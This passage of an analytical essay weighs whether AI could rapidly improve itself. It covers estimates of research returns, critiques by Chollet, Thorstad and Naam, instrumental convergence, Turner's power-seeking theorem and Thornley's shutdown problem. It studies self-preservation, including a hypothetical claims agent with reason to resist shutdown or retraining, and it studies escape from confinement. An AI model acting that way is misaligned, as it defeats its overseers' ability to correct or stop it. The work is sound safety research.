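|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
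| 4 to 8 | 1.66 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 8 to 16 | 2.34 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The three cases differ little in the first row. After two years, capability has reached 4 if $p$ is 0.5 and about 7.4 if $p$ is 1. If $p$ is 1.5, capability grows without limit as time approaches two years.

In this derivation the AIs become more numerous but no smarter. Ord says it describes an efficiency explosion or a "labour explosion", and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He thinks the model is a kind of lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making themselves smarter and would presumably do whichever helped more. Chan and colleagues account for smarter AIs by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to gains in capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could be wrong in either direction. A crowd of mediocre researchers may never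 equal one genius, in which case capability gains are worth more than the model assumes. But nobody knows how many researchers of ordinary ability a system that is "twice as smart" would replace, or even what "twice as smart" means.

### Is r above 1?

Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI takes over the research, because the same relation should hold for people. When the number of researchers in a field doubles, $r$ is above 1 if the efficiency of its software more than doubles, and below 1 if efficiency rises by less than that.

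Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared it with estimates of how fast software had improved. Their central estimates of $r$ range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models at the top. The 90 per cent interval for language models runs from about 1.07 to 3.2, so even its lower end is just above the threshold. The other two intervals, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, extend well below and above it.

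Paper counts are a crude measure of research effort. Language models use "residual connections", a design feature that came largely from computer vision, so counting only papers on language models misses some of the research behind them. It also misses the many people at AI companies who train models and publish nothing. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a rate of about 0.85 a year (in natural logarithms), computing power at 1.3 and the efficiency of training at 1.1. They give computing power two thirds of the weight in research effort and staff one third, so total effort grew at about 1.15 a year. Dividing the growth in training efficiency by the growth in effort gives an $r$ of about 0.96, just on the other side of the line. This estimate leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outsiders, and counting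 them would probably raise it.

Chan and colleagues use the estimates based on paper counts. They warn that these estimates may be too high because computing power was growing quickly throughout the period, and some software improvements, like the transformer, give their full benefit only on large computers. The estimates may also be too low because they mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run. Ho and Whitfill also show that a shortage of computing power for experiments could lower all their estimates to below 1.

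Forethought reports earlier estimates for other kinds of software, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raise the figures by up to a factor of two for later refinements to trained models, and plausibly by another factor of two for new capabilities, to reach a best guess of 1 to 4. They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would be constant. These adjustments are as large as the estimates themselves and are based on judgement rather than measurement. The evidence leans towards a value above 1, but I would not be surprised if a better study put it at 0.8.

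### How fast, if it is

Chan and colleagues turn these estimates into a forecast. Averaged over the three fields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, so $p$ is 1.39 and each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They start from a recent estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

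The forecast assumes that AI already does all the research, that $r$ doesn't fall, and that neither computing power nor data runs short. It also depends on an odd value of $\lambda$, 1.40, at which doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. Yet Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the things that slow research down, and Ord gives 1 as the upper limit for $\lambda$. When research effort and software both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, so the separate values are less reliable. If $\lambda$ is lowered to 1 and $r$ stays the same, $p$ is 1.28 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which is slower but still worrying.

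The equation also implies that, for any $p$ above 1, the pace reaches ten times its starting value when 90 per cent of the time to the asymptote has passed. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, the asymptote comes after 19 months, so the model goes from a tenfold speed-up to infinite capability in two months. The prediction for those two months isn't believable, because economists have tested Jones's equation on growth of a few per cent a year, and it contains no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. As Ho and Whitfill point out, even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, since they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

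If $r$ is below 1, progress eventually slows, but it may go a long way first. Eth and Davidson consider a case where $r$ is 0.7 and software doubles in the first month after full automation. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about thirtyfold in ten months, starting from systems that could already do all AI research. With an $r$ of 3, the four doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Whether $r$ is above or below 1 therefore matters much less in the first few months, when people would have to react, than in the long run.

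### Ord's two corrections

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of $A$. Replace $A^p$ with a general function $f(A)$, so that $dA/dt = f(A)$. Each small rise $dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$, and the time needed to climb from the starting level $A_0$ to infinity is the sum of all these:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

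If the integral is finite, there is an asymptote at $t^*$. For $f(A) = A^{1.5}$ and a starting level of 1, the integral equals 2, which matches the table. For $f(A) = A\log A$ it is infinite, so capability outgrows every exponential but never reaches an asymptote. Ord suggests that such a function might arise if $A$ is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of $A$ because they learn a little from one another.

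The practical difference is smaller than the mathematical one. If $A$ starts at about 2.7 and grows at the rate $A\log A$ per year, it passes 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and 500 million after three. Growth this fast would still worry an engineer who had to keep the system under control, even though $A$ never becomes infinite in finite time. The distinction matters more for interpreting data. If monthly growth rose from 10 per cent to 20, then 30, and continued in that pattern, $A$ would also stay finite at every point in time, although the early data would look like the start of an explosion to infinity.

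Ord's other correction is that developers improve AI in steps, whereas the equations treat improvement as continuous. Developers build a system, test it and use it to work on the next one. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time. Under the equation $dA/dt = A^2$, with capability $A$ starting at 1, capability approaches infinity as time nears one year. If each yearly step instead adds $A^2$, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. It grows enormously but is finite on every date, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

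Ord proves that the loop produces an asymptote if and only if two conditions hold. Generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and capability must grow without limit as the generations continue. He takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI researchers would run on the chips they improved. Each doubling of chip speed would halve the time to the next, so if the first took two years, infinitely many would fit into four years.

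How much each turn of the loop achieves matters surprisingly little to whether capability becomes infinite in finite time. If the $n$th turn takes $1/n$ of a year, the total time has no limit, so capability remains finite at any given time even if every turn multiplies it by an astronomical factor. If the $n$th turn takes $1/n^{1.01}$ of a year, the total time is finite, and a gain of only $1/n$ per turn is enough for capability to reach infinity in that time.

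Real generation times almost certainly have a floor. Developers can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of the whole. Eth and Davidson expect training time to keep falling because developers can split efficiency gains between shorter training runs and more capable models. For instance, a thirtyfold improvement in training efficiency could cut the length of a training run to a third and still leave a factor of ten for a more capable model. Ord accepts that this would work for a while, but expects the time to reach a minimum. His view seems more plausible, since testing a new system also takes time.

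He therefore expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress begins as an exponential at human speed. It becomes faster than exponential while AI takes over the work and shortens the loop, then settles into a much steeper exponential once the loop can't get any shorter. It levels off as software approaches some limit, which might be the best possible intelligence or merely the best that neural networks, silicon chips or the available data allow.

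As Ord says, none of this makes recursive self-improvement safe. If AI sped up research by a constant factor of ten and the curve otherwise kept its shape, the world would get a decade of progress every year. Premise 2 requires only that progress outpace human oversight, and that speedup might well be enough.

### What changes in the scenario

Without the single discovery, the other four premises have to describe millions of copies working in one or more companies, over several generations of models, rather than one system that improves itself overnight. Having many copies offers less protection than it might seem to, because copies of the same model have had the same training. If one of them tends to resist shutdown, the others probably do too. Chan and colleagues, like Ord, worry that misaligned systems could corrupt their successors. They add that as people do less of the research, they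 would lose both the opportunity and the skill to notice.

There would, however, be a run-up. AI should speed up research somewhat before it can do all of it, and Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains are probably approaching the threshold for an explosion but haven't reached it. Even after full automation, their figures imply a deceptively quiet start:

| Months after full automation | Pace of progress compared with the start |
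|---|---|
| 9.5 | 2 times |
| 14 | 4 times |
| 15 | 5 times |
| 17 | 10 times |

Half of the 19 months before the asymptote go by before the pace has even doubled. The original scenario has no such interval.

It is less clear whether outsiders would see the run-up. Yudkowsky, in his debate with Christiano, rejected the idea that the economy would give visible warning. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains one way it might not. Suppose AI accounts for 1 per cent of the world economy and grows fivefold every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. Total output rises by 7 per cent in the first year, 22 per cent in the second and 79 per cent in the third, and more than triples in the fourth. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, because output starts to double within a year before any four-year doubling is complete, even though AI grows at the same rate throughout. Companies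 would also use their best systems internally first, so much of the acceleration could happen before anyone outside knew. For that reason Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how much AI research is automated.

The time to respond would still be short. If AI progressed ten times faster than it does now, a three-month safety evaluation would take as long as two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace, and the system it tested would be long out of date by the end. Physical defences would fall behind too. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power would also become less effective, because better software would let developers reach the same capabilities with less computing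 power.

Forethought suggests that companies commit in advance not to exceed a set pace of software progress, such as five times the recent pace, without specific precautions. On Chan and colleagues' figures, a company that reached this limit and carried on would have about two months before the pace doubled again.

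## The case that self-improvement will be slow or fade

A software explosion requires automated researchers to become more productive faster than their work becomes harder. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives two reasons why this might not happen: new algorithms may get harder to find, and better software may depend on computing power, which companies can't add as easily as they can copy a program. People who expect either problem to prevent an explosion usually still think AI will keep improving. Many expect rapid progress, with AI doing more and more of the work, but they don't expect that progress to keep speeding itself up.

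### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, made a broad version of this case in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues, in a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, that a brain is part of a larger system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He adds that civilisation holds much of what we call human intelligence, and that our environment currently limits us more than our brains do. A gifted child born 20,000 years ago would not have discovered calculus, and a far more gifted one probably wouldn't have either. If Chollet is right, a better mind soon runs into limits outside itself.

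Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves. In *François Chollet*, a clip from an AI Podcast interview, he says this typically doesn't end in an explosion because no system exists in isolation, so improving one part turns another into the bottleneck. His main example is science. Each generation of scientists hands better instruments and theories to the next, which is a feedback loop, yet science has needed ever more effort to make steady progress.

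Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute). Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives almost supernatural control over the world. Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the civilisation of 2017 would have looked like magic to people in 1517. The second comparison supports Chollet more than Yudkowsky, because everything around people has changed since 1517 while their brains have stayed the same.

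The record of science is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that the number of researchers in two fields doubles every 20 years. In one field the technology doubles in efficiency every 40 years, so $r$, the returns to research effort, is 0.5. In the other it doubles every 10 years, so $r$ is 2. Both fields progress steadily with ever more researchers. If AIs took over the research, progress would slow down in the first field and accelerate in the second, so rising effort alone can't show which would happen.

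Chollet's moving bottleneck is a stronger objection to premise 1, the single missing discovery, than to a fast loop. One discovery usually improves one part of a system, but in a fast loop millions of automated researchers could work on every part at once.

The environment might still limit what automated researchers produce. A system can set itself a billion mathematics problems inside a data centre, but it can't learn there how a drug trial goes wrong or how a factory's staff react to a new manager. This is a good reason to doubt that automated research would quickly yield an AI that surpasses people at everything. It gives little reason to doubt the feedback loop, since AI research happens mostly on computers. A system superhuman only at software and AI research would also already be hard to oversee.

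### Diminishing returns and the burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving systems will soon surpass the average person's intelligence by several orders of magnitude. He argues that it depends on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't adequately supported. Ideas get harder to find and resources run short, so growth usually slows eventually, and anyone who predicts the opposite needs good evidence.

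Harris's *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, describes the hypothesis as a process in which each round of improvement leaves the system better equipped for the next. But improvement won't accelerate if the difficulty of finding the next improvement grows by more than the system's ability to find it.

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) published a similar argument on its blog, using chess as an example of diminishing returns. If a machine's intelligence $I$ improves at a rate proportional to $\log I$, its intelligence at time $T$ grows like $T\log T$. Between $T = 10$ and $T = 1{,}000$, that is a 300-fold increase, compared with 100-fold for linear growth. In this model a smarter machine always improves itself faster than a less intelligent one, but there is nothing like an explosion. The post concludes that people who predict an explosion have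 to explain why designing machines isn't like chess.

This is a fair answer to Good's "unquestionably", but it is less effective against the recent estimates of $r$. Thorstad couldn't have discussed most of them, since the journal accepted his paper in March 2024. They are the kind of evidence he found missing, though a sceptic could reasonably say that estimates scattered on both sides of 1 don't meet his standard.

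The burden of proof also depends on what someone is trying to decide. Someone forecasting an explosion has to show that it is likely, but a government deciding whether to prepare for one needs only a substantial chance of it, and uncertainty about $r$ is enough for that. Premise 2, that improvement would outrun human oversight, doesn't require growth over several orders of magnitude either, because systems could become too complicated for their overseers well before then.

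### Why more researchers may not mean faster research

Many ideas in AI have to be tested on large models, because some that work on small models fail on large ones. Suppose a company has 100,000 processors, and a convincing test takes 1,000 of them for two weeks. The company can run 100 tests at a time, or 2,600 a year. If it uses AIs as researchers and goes from a thousand researchers to a million, the limit is still 2,600. The extra researchers can choose tests more carefully and learn more from the results, but they also need processors to run on, which leaves fewer for tests.

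How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. Economists often describe this with an equation in which research output $Y$ depends on computing power $K$ and labour $L$:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The number $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, each input can largely stand in for the other, and below 1, a shortage of either one holds back the whole. If computing power stays at 1 and only labour grows, the results are very different:

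| Labour | Research output if σ = 0.5 | Research output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266 |

If $\sigma$ is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could at most double the pace of research. That would rule out a fast loop based on software alone, whatever $r$ was for human researchers.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the spending of four AI companies over about a decade, and their two models gave opposite answers. The first measured computing power directly and found that it and labour are substitutes, because companies shifted their budgets towards computing power as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. The second instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest current models. It found that the two inputs are complements,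 because companies spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments even as larger models made them more expensive.

The disagreement is therefore about how large experiments need to be. More efficient software lets the same processors run more small tests, which eases the bottleneck if small tests are good enough, but not if tests have to grow along with the largest models. Improving training data, which accounts for much of the recent progress, seems to benefit from many modest experiments, whereas the full advantage of the transformer appeared only in very large ones. A company short of computing power would presumably favor research that needs only small experiments, so the bottleneck would slow rapid self-improvement without necessarily stopping it.

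Tasks that resist automation cause a different problem. Suppose that AI makes 90 per cent of the work on a project instantaneous and people still do the other 10 per cent at their usual speed. A project that took 100 days now takes 10, so research goes only ten times faster, however brilliant the AI is. In general, if a share $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

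$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

When $f$ is 0.9 and $s$ is 100, the factor is 9.2, and making the AI another hundred times faster raises it only to about 10.

When $f$ rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the limit on the speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold, and it disappears once the last human task is automated. Research could look slow for years because of a few tasks, then accelerate sharply once AI learned to do them. Complete automation could therefore still produce an explosion, even if nearly complete automation didn't. Even a tenfold speed-up may be too fast for people to oversee.

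Dwarkesh Patel, who writes about AI and interviews researchers, doubts that many tasks will resist automation. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes him as saying that AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, where researchers can check the answers and give models thousands of rounds of practice. In such fields, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Patel adds that an automated researcher, working day and night at about ten times human speed, would do roughly 50 times as much each week as a human. His comparison with mathematics is only partly right, because a computer can check a proof in moments, while checking an idea about training large models may require training one, which makes computing power the bottleneck again.

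Training runs also take time. Suppose each generation of models takes six months, three for research and three for the main training run. If AI makes 90 per cent of the research instantaneous, nine days of research remain, and a generation takes about 100 days. Research is then ten times as fast, but overall progress is only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the research took no time, progress would only double. This is a strong objection to the idea that superintelligence could appear in a weekend, unless the decisive discovery works on a model that already exists. It is a weaker objection to self-improvement over a year or two, because developers can improve a model after its main training run and can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs.

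### Naam's calculation

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

On a scale where a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, today's loop would be between 0.1 and 0.2. If someone improves AI software by 10 per cent, then at a strength of 0.2 the better AI produces a further 2 per cent improvement, which leads to another 0.4 per cent, and so on, for a total of 12.5 per cent. At a strength of 0.1, the total is 11.1 per cent. AI contributes to its own development in both cases, but the further improvements quickly shrink towards zero.

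The loop is weak, in Naam's account, because something is lost at each step from more AI to better AI. In his October follow-up, Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments that each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments grow as a power of tokens, the exponent is

$$\frac{\ln 1.6}{\ln 124} \approx 0.1,$$

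and doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. Further losses follow, since longer training and longer thinking both bring diminishing returns.

Chan and colleagues reach a much more worrying result because they put $\lambda$, which measures how much extra researchers help, at 1.40. Keeping their $\beta$ of 1.01 but lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1–0.2 brings $r$ down to about the same range, 5 to 10 times below the threshold. This substitution is cruder than an estimate of the whole loop, but it shows that the two sides disagree widely about how much another million copies of an AI would contribute.

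Naam thinks that experiments with large teams of AI agents support the low figure. More agents finish many separate tasks sooner, but on a single hard problem the gains shrink quickly, and the clearest results are logarithmic or worse. Suppose output rises by one unit each time the number of agents doubles, so that 1,024 agents produce 10 units and about a million produce only 20. If each doubling of software efficiency also makes the next one 10 per cent harder, the work becomes 2.6 times harder after ten doublings. A thousandfold increase in agents over that period would only double their output, so progress would slow. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Nathan Lambert similarly predicts that the more agents and computing power companies apply to a problem, the more of the effort they will lose to friction and repetition.

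Naam also points out that AI can't yet do much research unaided. In OpenAI's internal data for the first seven months of 2026, its models succeeded without human intervention on 86 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a project needed 20 such tasks in a row and nobody corrected the failures, it would succeed about 5 per cent of the time. The longest research tasks that the models could complete 80 per cent of the time would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and July's result was no better than the seven-month average. For benchmark coding tasks, an extrapolation that Naam cites puts the equivalent length at about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, which is 16 times as long. He grants that the two kinds of task aren't directly comparable.

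These figures measure independence better than speed. If a model does a day's work and needs one five-minute correction, it has failed to work unaided but has still saved its user most of a day. The token figure has a similar weakness, because staff may have spent most of the extra tokens on other things, such as writing code or analysing results, and the experiments they did run may have been better chosen. A research company can also spread a million agents across thousands of different problems, and Naam himself agrees that independent jobs can scale in proportion to the number of workers.

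The best direct evidence against Naam comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two, with about 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. But Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, and METR stressed its uncertainty. Even if the estimate is right, doubling the pace once doesn't mean that the loop can keep accelerating by itself.

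Naam's estimate is reasonable evidence that today's loop is weak, though he calls it tentative and wants to revise it as better data arrive. It does nothing to rule out premise 1. He expects self-improvement to need conceptual breakthroughs to become self-sustaining, but doesn't claim they are impossible. If one made the loop ten times stronger, the result would look a lot like the feared scenario. Someone who accepts Naam's argument should worry less about gradual acceleration, but has no new reason to dismiss the possibility of a sudden discovery.

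### Capability and effect

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan with Sayash Kapoor, examines what happens after an AI becomes capable. It separates the invention of a method from its development into products and from the spread of those products through society. Language models, for example, are a method, and an AI code editor is a product. People first use the product, perhaps to make simple apps, and only later change how they work to take advantage of it. Each stage takes time, and a model's test scores don't show whether anyone can build a useful product with it.

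A hospital, for instance, can't use an excellent diagnostic model until someone has connected it to patient records, staff have learned when to trust it, and lawyers have decided who is liable for its mistakes. Improving the model doesn't speed up this work to the same degree. This is a persuasive reason to expect economic effects to lag behind capabilities, perhaps by decades in cautious industries.

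*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it a normal technology. Smith adds that adoption doesn't have to be slow everywhere. Factories adopted electric power rapidly once it was worthwhile, and each technology tends to produce many small, local bursts of growth.

Slow adoption is also least likely inside AI companies, where the feedback loop operates, because they build the tools and use them first, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt them. Salvaggio cites Anthropic's claim in May 2026 that its AI model, Claude, had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to doubt a sudden transformation of the economy, but it has little bearing on whether AI capability could leap ahead or accelerate inside a company.

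### What a slow takeoff leaves in place

Smith thinks that even if AI never improves faster than it does today, it will still become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. Naam also expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. Premise 3, that the system acts to preserve itself, doesn't depend on speed, because whatever makes a system resist shutdown, whether its training or the usefulness of staying in operation, would also be present in a gradual takeoff.

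Premise 5, that confinement would fail, is harder to judge. A slow takeoff gives people practice. If companies release a new generation every six months and the dangerous one is five years away, engineers can study the escape attempts of ten generations and repair their defences after each. But businesses would also spend those five years coming to depend on the systems, giving them more permissions and running them on more computers. Shutting one down would become expensive, and its owners might hesitate even if they still could. A system that broke into other people's machines also wouldn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it.

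## The case that a capable system would protect itself, and the objections

The usual argument for premise 3, that the system acts to preserve itself, is that an agent can't work toward its goal once it stops running. Suppose a company assigns an AI agent to clear a backlog of insurance claims. If the agent chooses whatever actions settle the most claims, it has a reason to keep running, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. It would have the same reason in almost any other job.

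*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the main source for the premise, lists self-protection among several drives. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted", which is much weaker than an animal's instinct. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, he expected self-protection because an advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals.

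Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, combined instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On this view, people cannot infer a machine's final goal from its intelligence, but they can still predict some of its intermediate goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow lists the intermediate goals in Bostrom's 2014 book: self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He disputes most of that list in *Instrumental Divergence*.

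Self-preservation and goal preservation can lead to opposite behaviour. The claims agent could accept a faster replacement with the same goal. But if the company plans to keep the agent running but retrain it to reject as many claims as possible, the agent has a strong reason to object. Omohundro treats the two as separate drives and allows for exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals. One of Gallow's examples is an agent whose only goal is to press a button that happens to change its goals.

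The case for both drives depends on an inference in Bostrom's thesis, from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the claim about what would help "goal realization" and the claim about what the agent is likely to do "goal pursuit". Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. In the same way, the claims agent might have a reason to resist shutdown and still not resist.

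### A theorem about random goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, choosing an action at each step. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's goal. They ask which actions are best under most reward functions.

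A small example shows the main idea. An agent chooses between shutdown, a state that it can never leave, and a branch that leads to $n$ other end states. If it takes the branch, it can pick any of those end states and stay there for ever. It cares only about its average reward in the long run. Since nobody knows its goal, suppose that chance sets the reward of each of the $n+1$ end states, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each state then has the same chance of having the highest reward, and shutdown is the best choice only if the highest reward happens to fall on it. Therefore

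$$P(\text{avoiding shutdown is optimal}) = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

| Other end states | Chance that avoiding shutdown is optimal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The general theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn independently. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. Suppose shutdown and two other end states have the rewards 5, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of the six possible orders, and in the other four it is best to avoid shutdown. For a wide class of environments, the theorem guarantees that the rearrangements in favour of shutdown never outnumber those against it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, going left might mean immediate death while the other directions lead to thousands of possible outcomes. Most reward functions then favour staying alive, even though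 most of them don't resemble the game's score.

The same paper defines power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from state $s$ onwards under reward function $R$. The discount rate $\gamma$ sets how much the agent values later rewards, from 0 (not at all) to nearly 1 (almost as much as immediate ones). The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control which state it is in now, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two end states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

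Applying the result from the small example to a real machine requires several assumptions. The agent must always act optimally, know exactly which state it is in, and be patient. If it cared only about its next reward, shutdown and the first step along the branch would have equal chances of being better, however many end states lay beyond that step. Every rearrangement of the rewards must also count equally, so that a goal that favours shutdown is as likely to arise as one with the same rewards rearranged. And shutdown must be one state among many. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal, that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, and that they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also give an example in which seeking power is a detour. One move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the less powerful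 position is the better choice for two out of three reward functions.

Thorstad challenges the assumption that shutdown is a single state. He imagines replacing it with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. In the small example with nine other end states, there was a 90 per cent chance that avoiding shutdown was optimal. If 81 Dreamland states replace shutdown, the chance that avoiding Dreamland is optimal falls to 9 in 90, or 10 per cent. If most agents really would wander into Dreamland, developers have an easy remedy. But a sophisticated agent might notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them alike, in which case counting states was not a good guide to its behaviour in the original example either.

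Figures like 90 per cent seem to depend on how many states a modeller draws, so we can't learn anything about a real system from them. But an agent that stays on can usually still shut down later, while an agent that has shut down can't turn itself back on. An agent unsure which outcome will be best therefore has some reason to stay on and keep both options available, however many states the model has.

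### Thornley's shutdown problem

Designers could accept that an agent has a reason to stay on and try to build one that lets people switch it off anyway. Nate Soares and colleagues called such an agent "corrigible" in 2015, and required it to tolerate correction, avoid deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave a narrower version in 2024, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out. Thornley wants an agent that

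1. shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

It is hard to satisfy all three conditions together. Let $U$ be the value that the agent expects if nobody presses the button and $P$ the value it expects if somebody does. If the chance of a press is $x$, the agent's expected value is

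$$xP + (1-x)U = U - x(U-P).$$

Suppose that $U$ is 10 and $P$ is 4, and that the chance of a press is 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone. By interfering, the agent can lower the chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90. Leaving the button alone is worth 7, preventing the press is worth 9.4 and causing it is worth 4.6, so the agent prevents it. If $P$ were greater than $U$, the agent would press the button itself. The agent has a reason to interfere unless $U$ and $P$ are exactly equal, and a designer could hardly keep them equal in every situation the agent meets.

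Thornley proves a similar result without assuming that the agent maximises an expected value. His agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and don't depend on which other options are available. It prefers higher chances of better outcomes, doesn't care how probability is split between outcomes it ranks equally, and plans by working backwards from what it would do later. Thornley also assumes that the agent cares about the effects of any interference with the button, but not about the interference itself.

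Thorstad objects mainly to that last assumption. He gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has found than leave it, but drops it when its owner says "drop it". The dog's preference changes once there is a request, whereas Thornley's theorem is about agents that nobody has asked to shut down. A request might change what an agent believes, because a human who wants to stop it probably has grounds for expecting harm. The request might also change what the agent values, if the agent cares about respecting people's wishes.

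Both effects depend on the agent having the right kind of goal. Suppose the claims agent cares only about settled claims. It learns little about claims from a request to shut down, but it does learn that someone is likely to press the button. Suppose also that it could lower the chance of a press to 5 per cent by interfering. Before the request, the chance was 10 per cent, so with the values above, interfering was worth 0.3. After the request, the chance is 90 per cent and interfering is worth 5.1. The request that reassures a considerate agent would therefore give this one a much stronger reason to interfere. Thorstad is right that the theorem can't show by itself that shutdown is hard. It shows that shutdown is hard for agents that care too little about what people want, and whether developers will build such agents is a separate question.

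Thornley's own way out is to remove the preference that causes the trouble. The theorem applies only to agents that prefer staying on to shutting down, or the reverse. He proposes an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length, so that it compares one hour of work with another hour of work but never a short run with a long one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents in this way to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button gave them more time. They scored the agents for neutrality, which is highest when an agent is equally likely to choose each available length:

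$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l} P(L=l)\,\log_2 P(L=l)$$

where $L$ is the length of the run. They also scored usefulness, meaning the number of coins an agent collected compared with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents did nearly as well as possible on both measures.

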